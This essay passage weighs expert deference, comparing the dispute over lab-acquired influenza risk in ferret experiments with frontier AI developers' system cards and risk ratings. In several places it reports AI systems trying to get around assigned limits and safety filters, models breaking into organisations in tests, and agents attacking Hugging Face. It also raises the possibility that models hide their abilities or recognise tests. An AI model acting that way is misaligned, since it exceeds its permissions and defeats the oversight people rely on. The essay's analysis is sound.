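4. For the number of deaths they assumed that the pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of 7 billion people, as past influenza pandemics have done, and kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected. They give the result as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths.
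5. The expected toll is then between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for every laboratory-year, or between 10,000 and more than 10 million for every full-time worker-year.

The lower figure in the fourth step appears to be a slip. The printed inputs give about 17 million deaths, and only a number close to that leads to the 2,000 in the last step. The slip does not affect the conclusion.

The two infection rates also differ much more than they seem to. A laboratory with ten full-time workers would have an infection about every 500 years at the first rate and about every ten years at the second. The rates differ partly because many people with permission to enter a select-agent laboratory spend little time there. Still, the best American records left the infection rate uncertain by a factor of about 50, even before anyone had argued about a particular virus.

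Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons why it might be wrong. It might overestimate the risk because most such work took place in laboratories with stricter precautions than ordinary level 3, and vaccines and drugs might protect the staff. The altered virus also might not spread among people, or might kill fewer than 1 percent of those it infected. The estimate could also be too low, since some countries had looser standards than the United States and the calculation counted only deaths.

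### A virologist's estimate

Fouchier (2015) replied the following month in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He objected that a general accident rate does not account for the pathogen being studied or the laboratory's precautions, and he calculated a figure for his own laboratory.

He began with the same American record but counted people instead of laboratories. About 10,000 people a year had access to select agents, or 70,000 person-years over the seven years. None of the 11 infections involved a virus, so he put the rate for viruses at less than 1 per 70,000 person-years, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per person-year. He then reduced this estimate three times.

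1. His staff worked through airtight gloves at sealed cabinets, had long training and handled animals in pairs. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how much these measures helped, and assumed a factor of at least 10. That left 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.
2. The staff had received a vaccine against H5N1. Influenza vaccines prevent about 65 percent of infections in healthy adults, which left about 5 × 10⁻⁷.
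3. Anyone who might have been exposed would immediately take an antiviral drug with an efficacy of about 80 percent. That left about 1 × 10⁻⁷ per person-year.

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so Fouchier expected less than one infection in a million years. He then took the same 5 to 60 percent chance of spread that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used and reduced it in three steps. A vaccinated and treated person would give off about 100 times less virus. Quarantine would cut the infected worker's contacts from about 100 to one at most, which he counted as another factor of 100. The virus had adapted to ferrets and spread less well among them than human influenza does, so he halved the remaining chance. This left a chance of spread between 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵.

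Multiplying the probability of infection by the probability of spread suggests that, among ten workers, an infection that spreads would occur less than once every 33 billion years. Fouchier pointed out that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old and called the risk negligible.

### Where the difference comes from

For a laboratory of ten people, Fouchier's estimate is about 40 million times lower than the one Lipsitch and Inglesby drew from the select-agent record.

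| Step | Times lower in Fouchier's estimate |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one infection counted, instead of four | 4 |
| Ten people with access, instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs | 5 |
| *Chance of infection, all five steps* | *about 2,000* |
| Infected worker gives off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
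| Virus adapted to ferrets | 2 |
| *Chance of spread, all three steps* | *20,000* |

The chance of spread therefore accounts for most of the difference, and nearly all of its effect comes from two round numbers, both factors of 100. Using the other infection rate, 1 percent per full-time worker, widens the gap in the chance of infection to a factor of about 100,000, which is larger than the gap in the chance of spread. Even then, the two factors of 100 are the largest of Fouchier's own reductions.

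Those two steps, treatment and quarantine, come after a worker has caught the virus, and Fouchier's bench experience covers that part of the problem least. How much treatment reduces infectiousness and whether quarantine begins in time are questions about patients and their contacts. His daily work taught him a great deal about the sealed cabinets, yet he claimed only a factor of 10 for them.

### The answers to Fouchier

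Lipsitch and Inglesby went through his factors one at a time in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), published in the same journal.

They first addressed the absence of viral infections. A record of 2,044 laboratory-years without one is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.15 percent, only slightly below the 0.2 percent that Fouchier wanted to replace. This follows from the same 3/*n* rule that limits what a tester can conclude from harmless conversations with a model. They added that viruses had infected people in or from high-containment laboratories in five other places, including Singapore, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

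They called the factor of 10 for better precautions arbitrary, although they agreed that an impartial assessor should give such precautions some credit. They also thought Fouchier had counted the benefit of vaccines and drugs twice, because many workers in the American record had already received them. They thought the drugs and vaccine together would make an infected person perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

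Their most damaging objection is that several of Fouchier's safeguards depend on someone noticing the accident. Staff can't give a drug to, or quarantine, a colleague who doesn't know that she has been exposed. Merler and colleagues' simulation put the chance that an infection goes unnoticed at about 5 to 15 percent. If *u* is that chance, and quarantine reduces spread a hundredfold when it happens and not at all when it does not, the average chance of spread falls to a fraction

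$$r = \frac{1-u}{100} + u$$

of what it was. With *u* at 10 percent, *r* is about 0.11, so quarantine makes spread about 9 times less likely instead of 100 times. Even perfect quarantine could not do better than a factor of 10. The same unnoticed accident would also leave the worker without the antiviral drug, so the safeguards fail together and multiplying them as though they were independent makes the risk look too small.

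Staff can also carry a virus out of the laboratory by mistake. Three accidents at US federal laboratories in 2014 happened because people sent out or moved material that they wrongly believed to be harmless. One involved H5N1, and the people who received it were outside the containment meant to protect them. Fouchier's precautions would not have applied to them either. Fouchier wrote that more than a century of research had passed with no recorded release of influenza. Blacksell and colleagues count the H5N1 shipment as an escape, though nobody is known to have caught the virus from it.

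Finally, Lipsitch and Inglesby argued, following the philosopher Toby Ord and his colleagues, that anyone who calculates a very small risk must allow for the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's reasoning contains a serious error, and that in that case the true risk is 0.01 percent a year, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure. This possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times the highest risk that Fouchier calculated. Even a reader who is 99.9 percent sure that Fouchier is right should therefore not accept a figure close to 33 billion years.

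### What Fouchier knew that his critics did not

Fouchier was right that his laboratory differed from the average one, and he had evidence that outsiders lacked. He had measured antibody levels in his vaccinated staff, which averaged 987, while 40 generally counts as protective against seasonal influenza. He also tested whether the viruses he studied responded to the drug. An estimate that omitted such facts would overstate the risk from Erasmus MC, and Lipsitch and Inglesby did not claim to know by how much.

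He also pointed to a decade of similar experiments without a recorded infection. But even if ten laboratories had each worked for ten years without one, this would show only that the yearly rate was probably below 3 percent, 15 times the rate he thought too high.

Each side thought the other was inconsistent about ferrets. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread badly among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that scientists had justified the experiments by saying that ferrets show which bird viruses might cause a human pandemic, and that Fouchier himself had called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If ferrets are a poor guide to people, the experiments are less dangerous but also less useful. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave a hypothetical example in which a quarter of such viruses would be dangerous to humans. The risk would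 then fall only to a quarter of their estimate, while health officials who relied on the experiments would be responding to harmless strains three times out of four. Fouchier held that scientists can learn how airborne spread works from ferrets, even if each result needs checking before anyone applies it to people.

They also disagreed about how deadly the virus would be. Fouchier thought that the 60 percent death rate for H5N1 was far too high because doctors miss mild cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that specialists had refuted the main study behind that view, though they did not regard the question as settled. Fouchier also noted that no ferret had died after catching the altered virus through the air. Only six ferrets had caught it that way, so the result is consistent with a true death rate of up to 46 percent.

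Both sides had reasons to be biased. Fouchier disclosed that he did this kind of research and received funding for it. Lipsitch and Inglesby, who had already campaigned against it, wanted people without a personal stake to direct the official assessment. The most useful assessor would have had Fouchier's data about his laboratory but no experiment to defend. AI companies now promise roughly this arrangement with their embedded evaluators.

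### Virology has opacity of its own

Virologists can read the whole genome of a virus and still have trouble working out what the virus will do, much as AI developers can read every weight of a model and have trouble predicting its behavior. In 2001 Australian researchers published an experiment with mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice. They were looking for a way to control mouse populations and had given the virus a gene that affects the immune system. The altered virus killed mice that had been vaccinated against ordinary mousepox, which surprised the researchers.

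People worried that someone might do the same to smallpox. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes the debate about whether the researchers should have published. The Australian government thought publishing was safer, largely because another group might otherwise add such a gene to a contagious virus without considering how dangerous the result could be. Officials thus expected that competent scientists could make the same mistake, and that their general knowledge of viruses would not warn them. The experiment resembles the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which researchers also made a narrow change for an innocent purpose and got a harmful effect elsewhere.

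The same mutation can have different effects in different viruses because its effect depends on the rest of the genome, which biologists call epistasis. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote in 2014 that this made predicting the pandemic risk of a strain "more of an art than a science". The mutations identified in the ferret experiments did not reliably have the same effect even in other H5N1 viruses. Scientists had long treated another mutation as a warning sign of severe disease and easy spread, and they were alarmed to find it in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus. Fouchier's laboratory was the first to show that it made no detectable difference in that virus.

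The opposite error could have been worse. The 2009 pandemic virus, which killed at least 100,000 people, generally lacked that mutation. Anyone who had screened animal viruses for the mutation beforehand might have dismissed this one. In their 2015 reply, Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that no validated method existed for predicting pandemic risk, and six weeks earlier they had written that nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain in advance. Computational biology has changed considerably since then and may have eased these limits. But pandemics are so rare that a new method could be tested on very few cases.

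Animal experiments are a better guide to a virus's hazards than its genome alone. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues, 2015) compared 240 estimates of how often an infected ferret or person infects those exposed to them. Spread among ferrets explained 66 percent of the variation in spread among people. That is a strong relationship for an animal model, which counts against treating ferret results as irrelevant to humans. However, the study compared broad subtypes of influenza, and a single altered strain could differ greatly from this pattern.

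Belser, Barclay, Fouchier and colleagues (2018), in *Ferrets as Models for Influenza Virus Transmission Studies and Pandemic Risk Assessments*, report that the conditions and results of ferret experiments also vary among laboratories, and propose common standards. *Viral factors in influenza pandemic risk assessment* (2016) calls ferrets the gold standard among small animals but adds that they are "not a true substitute for humans". AI developers face the same difficulty when they test a model in a simulated company to predict what it will do in a real one.

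### Virology and frontier AI side by side

| | Virology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of mechanism | Well-tested general concepts, but weak prediction from a genome | Complete access to the weights, but few general concepts |
| Stability of the object | High for known pathogens, low for altered ones | Each model stays the same, but companies soon replace it |
| Record of accidents | Decades of incomplete reports and a few rough rates | A few years of incidents and no rates, but detailed logs |
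| Fit between daily work and hazard | Close for infections at work, loose for pandemics | Close for staff who test agents, loose for most others |

Virologists understand mechanisms in their field better than AI researchers do in theirs. They know what a virus has to do to infect a cell, which parts of it the immune system recognises, and often why a drug stops it. Interpretability researchers are still looking for higher-level concepts of this kind. These concepts help a virologist explain a result and rule out many possibilities, but the mousepox experiment and the misleading mutations show that they do not let her reliably predict what a change to the genome will do.

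The virologist's advantage in stability depends on what she is working with. In July 2014, staff moving laboratories at the US National Institutes of Health found old vials of smallpox virus in cold storage, which Blacksell and colleagues mention as a failure to keep track of stocks. The effects of smallpox were already known, so no new experiments were needed to establish them. But an altered virus is new by design, and the person who makes one is in much the same position as a developer with a newly trained model. The developer is better off in one respect, because saved weights do not mutate and she can run the model again from the same starting point as often as she likes.

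Virology's accident records are less far ahead of AI's than their age would suggest. Virologists were counting infections long before anyone trained a language model, and laboratories have learned from the deaths and outbreaks on record. Yet basic rates are still uncertain by a factor of 50 or more. AI companies could have better records fairly soon, since software can log everything an agent does, whereas an infected technician often can't say when the exposure happened. But someone has to read the logs, and in the months before the attack on Hugging Face, most went unread.

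Virologists and people who train AI models seem to differ most in how closely their work matches the hazard, but the difference is smaller than it first appears. A virologist who makes a mistake may catch the disease herself, which gives her prompt feedback and a good reason to be careful. Most people who train models spend their days on errors, data and faulty processors, and dangerous behavior in the finished model does them no harm. But the virologist's feedback is only about infections in the laboratory. Nobody learns from daily work how a pandemic begins, and Fouchier's estimate was most open to challenge at the point where the virus left the building. Some AI staff also work close to the hazard, such as those who watch agents try to break out of a test.

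The contrast with frontier AI therefore mostly holds for a known pathogen in a familiar laboratory. A virologist can judge the hazards of such work much better than an outsider can, and probably better than a developer can judge those of an AI agent in a new setting. The contrast is much weaker for an altered virus that might spread among people. The virologist still has better concepts and a longer record of accidents to draw on than the developer does, but she too is extrapolating from tests on a stand-in. An epidemiologist with no laboratory experience may be better at judging what would happen if the virus escaped.

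## When to defer to AI developers

Whether to defer to AI developers depends on what one wants to know, just as a virologist may be the right person to ask about an infection in her laboratory but not about a pandemic. The general question of whether to defer combines at least four narrower ones.

| Question | Who is better placed | What to ask for before accepting a developer's word |
|---|---|---|
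| What did the model do in tests? | The developer, and any outsider who can repeat the tests | Number of runs, exact version, which safeguards were on, which results the company left out |
| What will it do in conditions like those tests? | A developer that monitors use, together with people who know the setting | Evidence that the tests resemble real use, and results from after release |
| What will later models do in new conditions? | Nobody has shown a reliable advantage | Dated probabilities, and a full list of earlier forecasts |
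| What risk should society accept? | Legislators and the public, with technical advice | Who would suffer the harm, who profits, and what a precaution would cost |

### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. She can't check their reasons directly, but Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she can use: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

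Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who argues fluently may only be good at debating. Agreement adds little if the second expert would have repeated the first one's opinion whether or not it was true. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported Amodei's September 2026 call for slower AI development. The four run competing companies but have similar information and some of the same interests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be.

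Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. She can judge them without expertise, because anyone can check some expert claims once enough time has passed. For example, a novice who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still look at the sky on the day an astronomer predicted. She can
 check a developer's forecast of a model's score on a public test in the same way, but there is no date on which she could check a claim that some risk is "low".

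An outsider can use two experts' interests to choose between them when one has a reason to mislead and the other does not. This helps less when both have something at stake, as in the dispute over Fouchier's ferret experiments. A whole community can also share a bias, and then counting how many of its members agree does not protect her against it.

### A test result in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card

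When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes its abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, includes tests in which people asked the model to carry out malicious tasks as an agent. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused least often. It also complied most often with requests for harmless security work and for work that could serve either attackers or defenders.

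Readers can trust this result a good deal, because Anthropic ran the tests and has the records, and the result is unflattering to a product it was launching that day. Outsiders with access to the model can also try similar requests. But the result doesn't show how often a criminal would succeed with the finished product, because Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses there. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) explains that the company sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, and that a separate program screens the actions of coding agents before they run.

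Results that flatter the developer need more checking. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85 percent less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. According to Help Net Security, the company described every attempt as low in severity and "self-reported", presumably by the model. The count would therefore leave out any attempts that nobody noticed.

A percentage like this is also hard to interpret without the counts behind it. Suppose the older model made 20 attempts and the newer one made 3 in the same number of runs. That is a reduction of 85 percent, but if the attempts were independent, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 50 and 97 percent. If the counts were 200 and 30, the range would narrow to about 78 to 90 percent.

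### From tests to ordinary use

Developers can report their tests honestly and still be wrong about how well their system will work in practice. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a program that Epic sold to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The old records used for testing included that information, but it would not be available for a patient whose sepsis nobody had yet noticed. A doctor who knew when such prescriptions get written might have spotted the mistake without knowing much about machine learning.

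The same essay describes Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved strangely in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a few turns.

These examples are reasons to ask how closely a company's tests resemble real use. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic describes new alignment tests with longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, and concedes that the testing still has limits. These tests are more informative about failures that have already happened than about kinds of failure that nobody has seen.

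### Trusting a system for its record

Computational reliabilism is Durán's name for his view that people can rely on an algorithm they don't understand. On his account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from outside the algorithm, and includes technical performance, good scientific practice in building and using it, and scrutiny by a competent community.

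A good track record is part of this evidence but is not enough. Durán defines reliability as a propensity to give good results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. He points out that Ptolemy's model of the heavens predicted the planets' positions well although it was wrong about how they move. An astronomer could have relied on it to predict where the planets would appear next month, but not to plan a flight to Mars.

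Frontier models have a large but short record of everyday use. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and its successor 60 days later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs from internal use involved attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or rarer attempts to reach a service illegitimately. That is a good rate for many purposes, but it could still mean up to 100 such attempts in a million outputs.

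The record also covers only some kinds of work. Millions of successful conversations are good evidence about the next ordinary conversation, but little evidence about how hundreds of agents will behave when working together for days. And if a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. So computational reliabilism supports trusting a particular model for a particular range of tasks, but not "frontier AI" in general. It supports trusting a developer's safety forecasts only if those forecasts have a good record.

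### The rating of misalignment risk as "low"

In the summary of the same Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. This rating appears alongside the test results, but nobody measured it, and it covers situations that the tests could not reproduce.

Anthropic had recently raised its rating of the risk of misaligned autonomous actions. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) put the risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". In the Opus 5 card of 24 July 2026, Anthropic still rated it very low, reasoning that Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the rating to low. Anthropic said it had become less certain after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

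Anthropic deserves credit for raising its estimate when the evidence got worse, but some of that evidence predated the July rating. Six days after publishing that rating, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations in tests dating back to April. When it rated the risk as very low, it had either not yet found these break-ins or not yet taken full account of them. In either case, the rating depended on what the company had noticed in its own records, which no outside reader could have checked.

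Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the argument behind the rating. One of the argument's eight main claims is that severe, unknown misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim partly with its experience of earlier models and partly with its tests of current ones. It also lists ways it might be wrong. Models may hide their abilities better or recognise tests more often than it believes, or they may change suddenly as they grow.

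If a model can recognise tests, several supports for the argument could fail together, as Fouchier's safeguards would after an unnoticed accident. If two checks are independent and each misses a hidden fault 20 percent of the time, both will miss it 4 percent of the time. But if the model can defeat both by recognising tests, both could miss it as much as 20 percent of the time.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the true risk may keep rising until a disaster happens. If one person puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1 percent and another puts it at 10 percent, the first gives three years without a disaster a probability of 0.99³, or 97 percent, and the second gives it 0.90³, or 73 percent. Three years without a disaster therefore favour the first person's estimate by a factor of only 1.3.

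thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, also complains that models now do so well on Anthropic's tests of autonomy that the tests have stopped being informative, and that the company is "going on vibes". That is too harsh if it means that Anthropic has no evidence. Its staff have seen more of its models' behaviour than anyone else, so their judgement deserves more weight than a stranger's hunch. But the rating deserves less trust than the test result, even though both come from the same company in the same document.

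Before accepting a risk rating of "low", a reader should ask what probability it stands for, over what period, what evidence would raise it, and who outside the company has checked it. The Opus 5.5 card's summary of these ratings cites outside testing that supports Anthropic's conclusion about AI research and development, but none for the rating of misalignment risk. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic gave METR all the text it had redacted from its pilot report and asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

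### Amodei's forecast of self-improving AI

Ten days before the Opus 5.5 card, the head of the same company wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry. He also worried that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

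Insiders ought to be able to judge the claim about the present, since they have records of how fast their own work is going. But Anthropic made more restrained claims in its other publications that month. In its card of 1 September, it described the model's ability to speed up the company's research as in line with current trends. On 22 September, it wrote that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development in a sustained way. These statements may be consistent with Amodei's, because progress can become much faster without doubling in speed, and he was writing about the whole industry. But someone who read only his essay would probably have imagined a larger effect than his company had measured, so readers should ask for the measured figure.

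In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that full self-improvement might make it harder for people to keep control of AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that others doubted the company's account. When outside evaluators examined the company's data in October, both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

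The claim about the next 6 to 12 months deserves even less trust. It concerns models that did not exist yet, in conditions that nobody had tested, so nobody, including Amodei, had received prompt feedback on similar predictions. It is also hard to check, because if companies slow down and nothing goes wrong in 2027, that would not refute a warning about what would have happened otherwise. Amodei may be right, and his essay is a reason to investigate. But his position gives him much less authority on this than his staff have on how often Opus 5.5 refused a request.

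### Confidence at a distance

The claims in Amodei's essay were bolder than the measurements in his company's system cards, which fits a pattern that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. MacKenzie found that people who worked closely on guidance and testing knew how many assumptions lay behind the official accuracy figures. People committed to the missile programmes who only used the figures were more confident in them. Those who opposed the programmes or preferred another technology, such as bombers, had the most doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because the confident users are at the bottom of a dip on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

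The venture capital firm that declared the black-box problem "resolved" was likewise more confident than the researchers working on it. News reports can also misstate details. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent on a test of command-line tasks, compared with 57.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra. It calls the difference "8.5% higher efficiency", although the test measures how well models complete tasks, not how efficiently. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the attack on Hugging Face as the behaviour of an agent in a joint project between Hugging Face and another company. A legislator who relied on that article would not learn that the other company's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

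MacKenzie's graph shows a rough pattern that has exceptions. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) that climate modellers sometimes saw the faults in their own models less clearly than other scientists did. It can also be hard to say who counts as a producer. Amodei is a trained researcher, but as chief executive he mostly relies on measurements that other people make. It therefore helps to ask the person who ran the test what she is unsure about.

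### Whether warnings deserve more trust than reassurances

People usually find a statement more credible when it harms the speaker. A company that calls its product safe is expected to do so, whereas one that calls its product dangerous seems to have little reason to lie. Bayes' rule shows what this argument depends on:

$$\frac{P(D \mid W)}{P(\text{not } D \mid W)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(W \mid \text{not } D)}$$

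Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a danger from AI is real. She also thinks the company developing it would warn of the danger 60 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. After a warning, she should raise her estimate to 60 percent. But if warnings also bring in investors or favourable laws, the company might warn 40 percent of the time when there is no danger. She should then raise her estimate only to 27 percent.

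Amodei's warnings may benefit Anthropic, because saying that AI will soon build its own successors implies that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful. Outlook India notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing. Alberto reports that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of that listing, while others thought Amodei had not gone nearly far enough. Alberto also reports that China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei writes that earlier warnings also brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture, which means using regulation to protect established companies.

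Amodei's proposal would also cost Anthropic less than it first appears. He argues that if companies slowed down together, they could work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The laws he outlines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, which small companies would find harder to afford. But the laws would also limit how far AI could improve itself, which would restrict the leading companies most because they are closest to building AI that can do so. It is therefore unclear whether the laws would help Anthropic on balance.

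A developer's possible motive for giving a warning is a reason to give it less weight, but it isn't evidence that the danger is unreal. The Hugging Face attack happened whatever Amodei hoped to gain by writing about it. Anthropic's admission that its new model refuses malicious requests less often than others is specific and does little to impress investors. When OpenAI shelves a finished model, it gives up revenue. Both are better evidence than a general warning about how powerful AI will become. Reassurances also deserve more trust when they are specific and someone outside the company could show them to be false.

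### Generalist forecasters as an alternative

Because developers have conflicts of interest and little track record on questions about later models, some people would rather defer to superforecasters, who have strong records on other subjects and usually no financial stake in AI. Defenders of superforecasters argue that the effects of AI depend on regulation, technical progress and how fast businesses adopt it, and that nobody has a verified record of forecasting all three. They think an average of many fairly independent forecasts is probably better than one expert's theory.

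Critics, including some forecasters, reply that a track record counts only in the field where someone earned it. A champion at forecasting elections, for example, would not be the best person to choose a chess move. The critics also say that many superforecasters know little about the arguments for AI risk and rely on the observation that new technologies have rarely threatened humanity, when AI is more like a new species than a new technology. But the dispute is mostly about which comparison is right, so critics who dismiss forecasters for choosing the wrong one are partly assuming their own conclusion.

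The forecasters' record on AI does count against them, though it is possible to work out roughly how much. Suppose that a reader had trusted the specialists and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament equally. When an AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, she should have multiplied the odds in favour of the specialists by the ratio of the two groups' forecasts:

$$\frac{0.086}{0.023} \approx 3.7$$

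She would then put 79 percent of her trust in the specialists and 21 percent in the superforecasters. That is a substantial change, but it comes from one question about mathematics. The result is much weaker evidence about which group to believe when they forecast whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

Forecasting questions are often narrower than they sound. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity". Forecasters put the chance of parity by 2040 at 95 percent, but the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. Passing such exams does not show that an AI could replace a physicist, so forecasters could answer every question like this correctly without establishing what AI will do to society.

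### Whether only insiders can regulate

The argument that only the industry can set limits on AI, as Schmidt claimed in 2023, confuses estimating a risk with deciding whether to accept it. Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a harm *H* that otherwise has probability *p*. On a simple calculation the precaution is worth taking if

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

Developers may have useful evidence about *p*, but they have no special authority on how to value a death or a delayed medical treatment, or on whether some people may put others at risk for profit. A legislator also doesn't need to be convinced by a forecast before acting on it. Amodei thought a takeover of the internet might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If a $2 billion precaution would prevent a $200 billion loss, it would be worth taking at any probability above 1 percent. But slowing AI down would also delay the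 cures that Amodei expects from it, and someone who expects the same cures might put the cost of the precaution far higher.

Even well-informed people disagree about which mistake would be worse. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Canadian parliamentarians that "nobody has a crystal ball" (testimony recorded by openparliament.ca). He concluded that governments should fund research to reduce the uncertainty and make sure they avoid the catastrophic cases. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also calls for reducing uncertainty, but warns that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Testing a model cannot settle how much of one danger to accept to avoid the other.

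Governments do need technical help with the other questions, but they can get it without handing over the decision. Some recent proposals would have the state set safety goals and license private organisations to check whether companies meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay these organisations, giving them a reason to be lenient. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Insurers would also have little accident data, but they could demand records from a company before agreeing to cover it.

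### Whether anyone's guess is as good

Developers still know more than outsiders about some things, even if nobody understands the models. Anthropic's staff know how often Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests, while an outsider who had not read the system card or run similar tests would have to guess. They also know which safeguards were off and which tests gave confusing results. A company that monitors its own systems also has evidence about ordinary use soon after release that no academic can match.

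The idea that insiders and outsiders guess equally well is most plausible for later models in new conditions, where no group has a good record. Even there, someone who knows that 700 agents joined an attack nobody had asked for can make a better guess, because they can rule out the assumption that agents will always work alone. A poor record among experts also doesn't improve anyone else's. If a question is hard enough to divide the experts, a newcomer has reason to be less confident too, although people who see experts disagree often rely on their own opinion instead.
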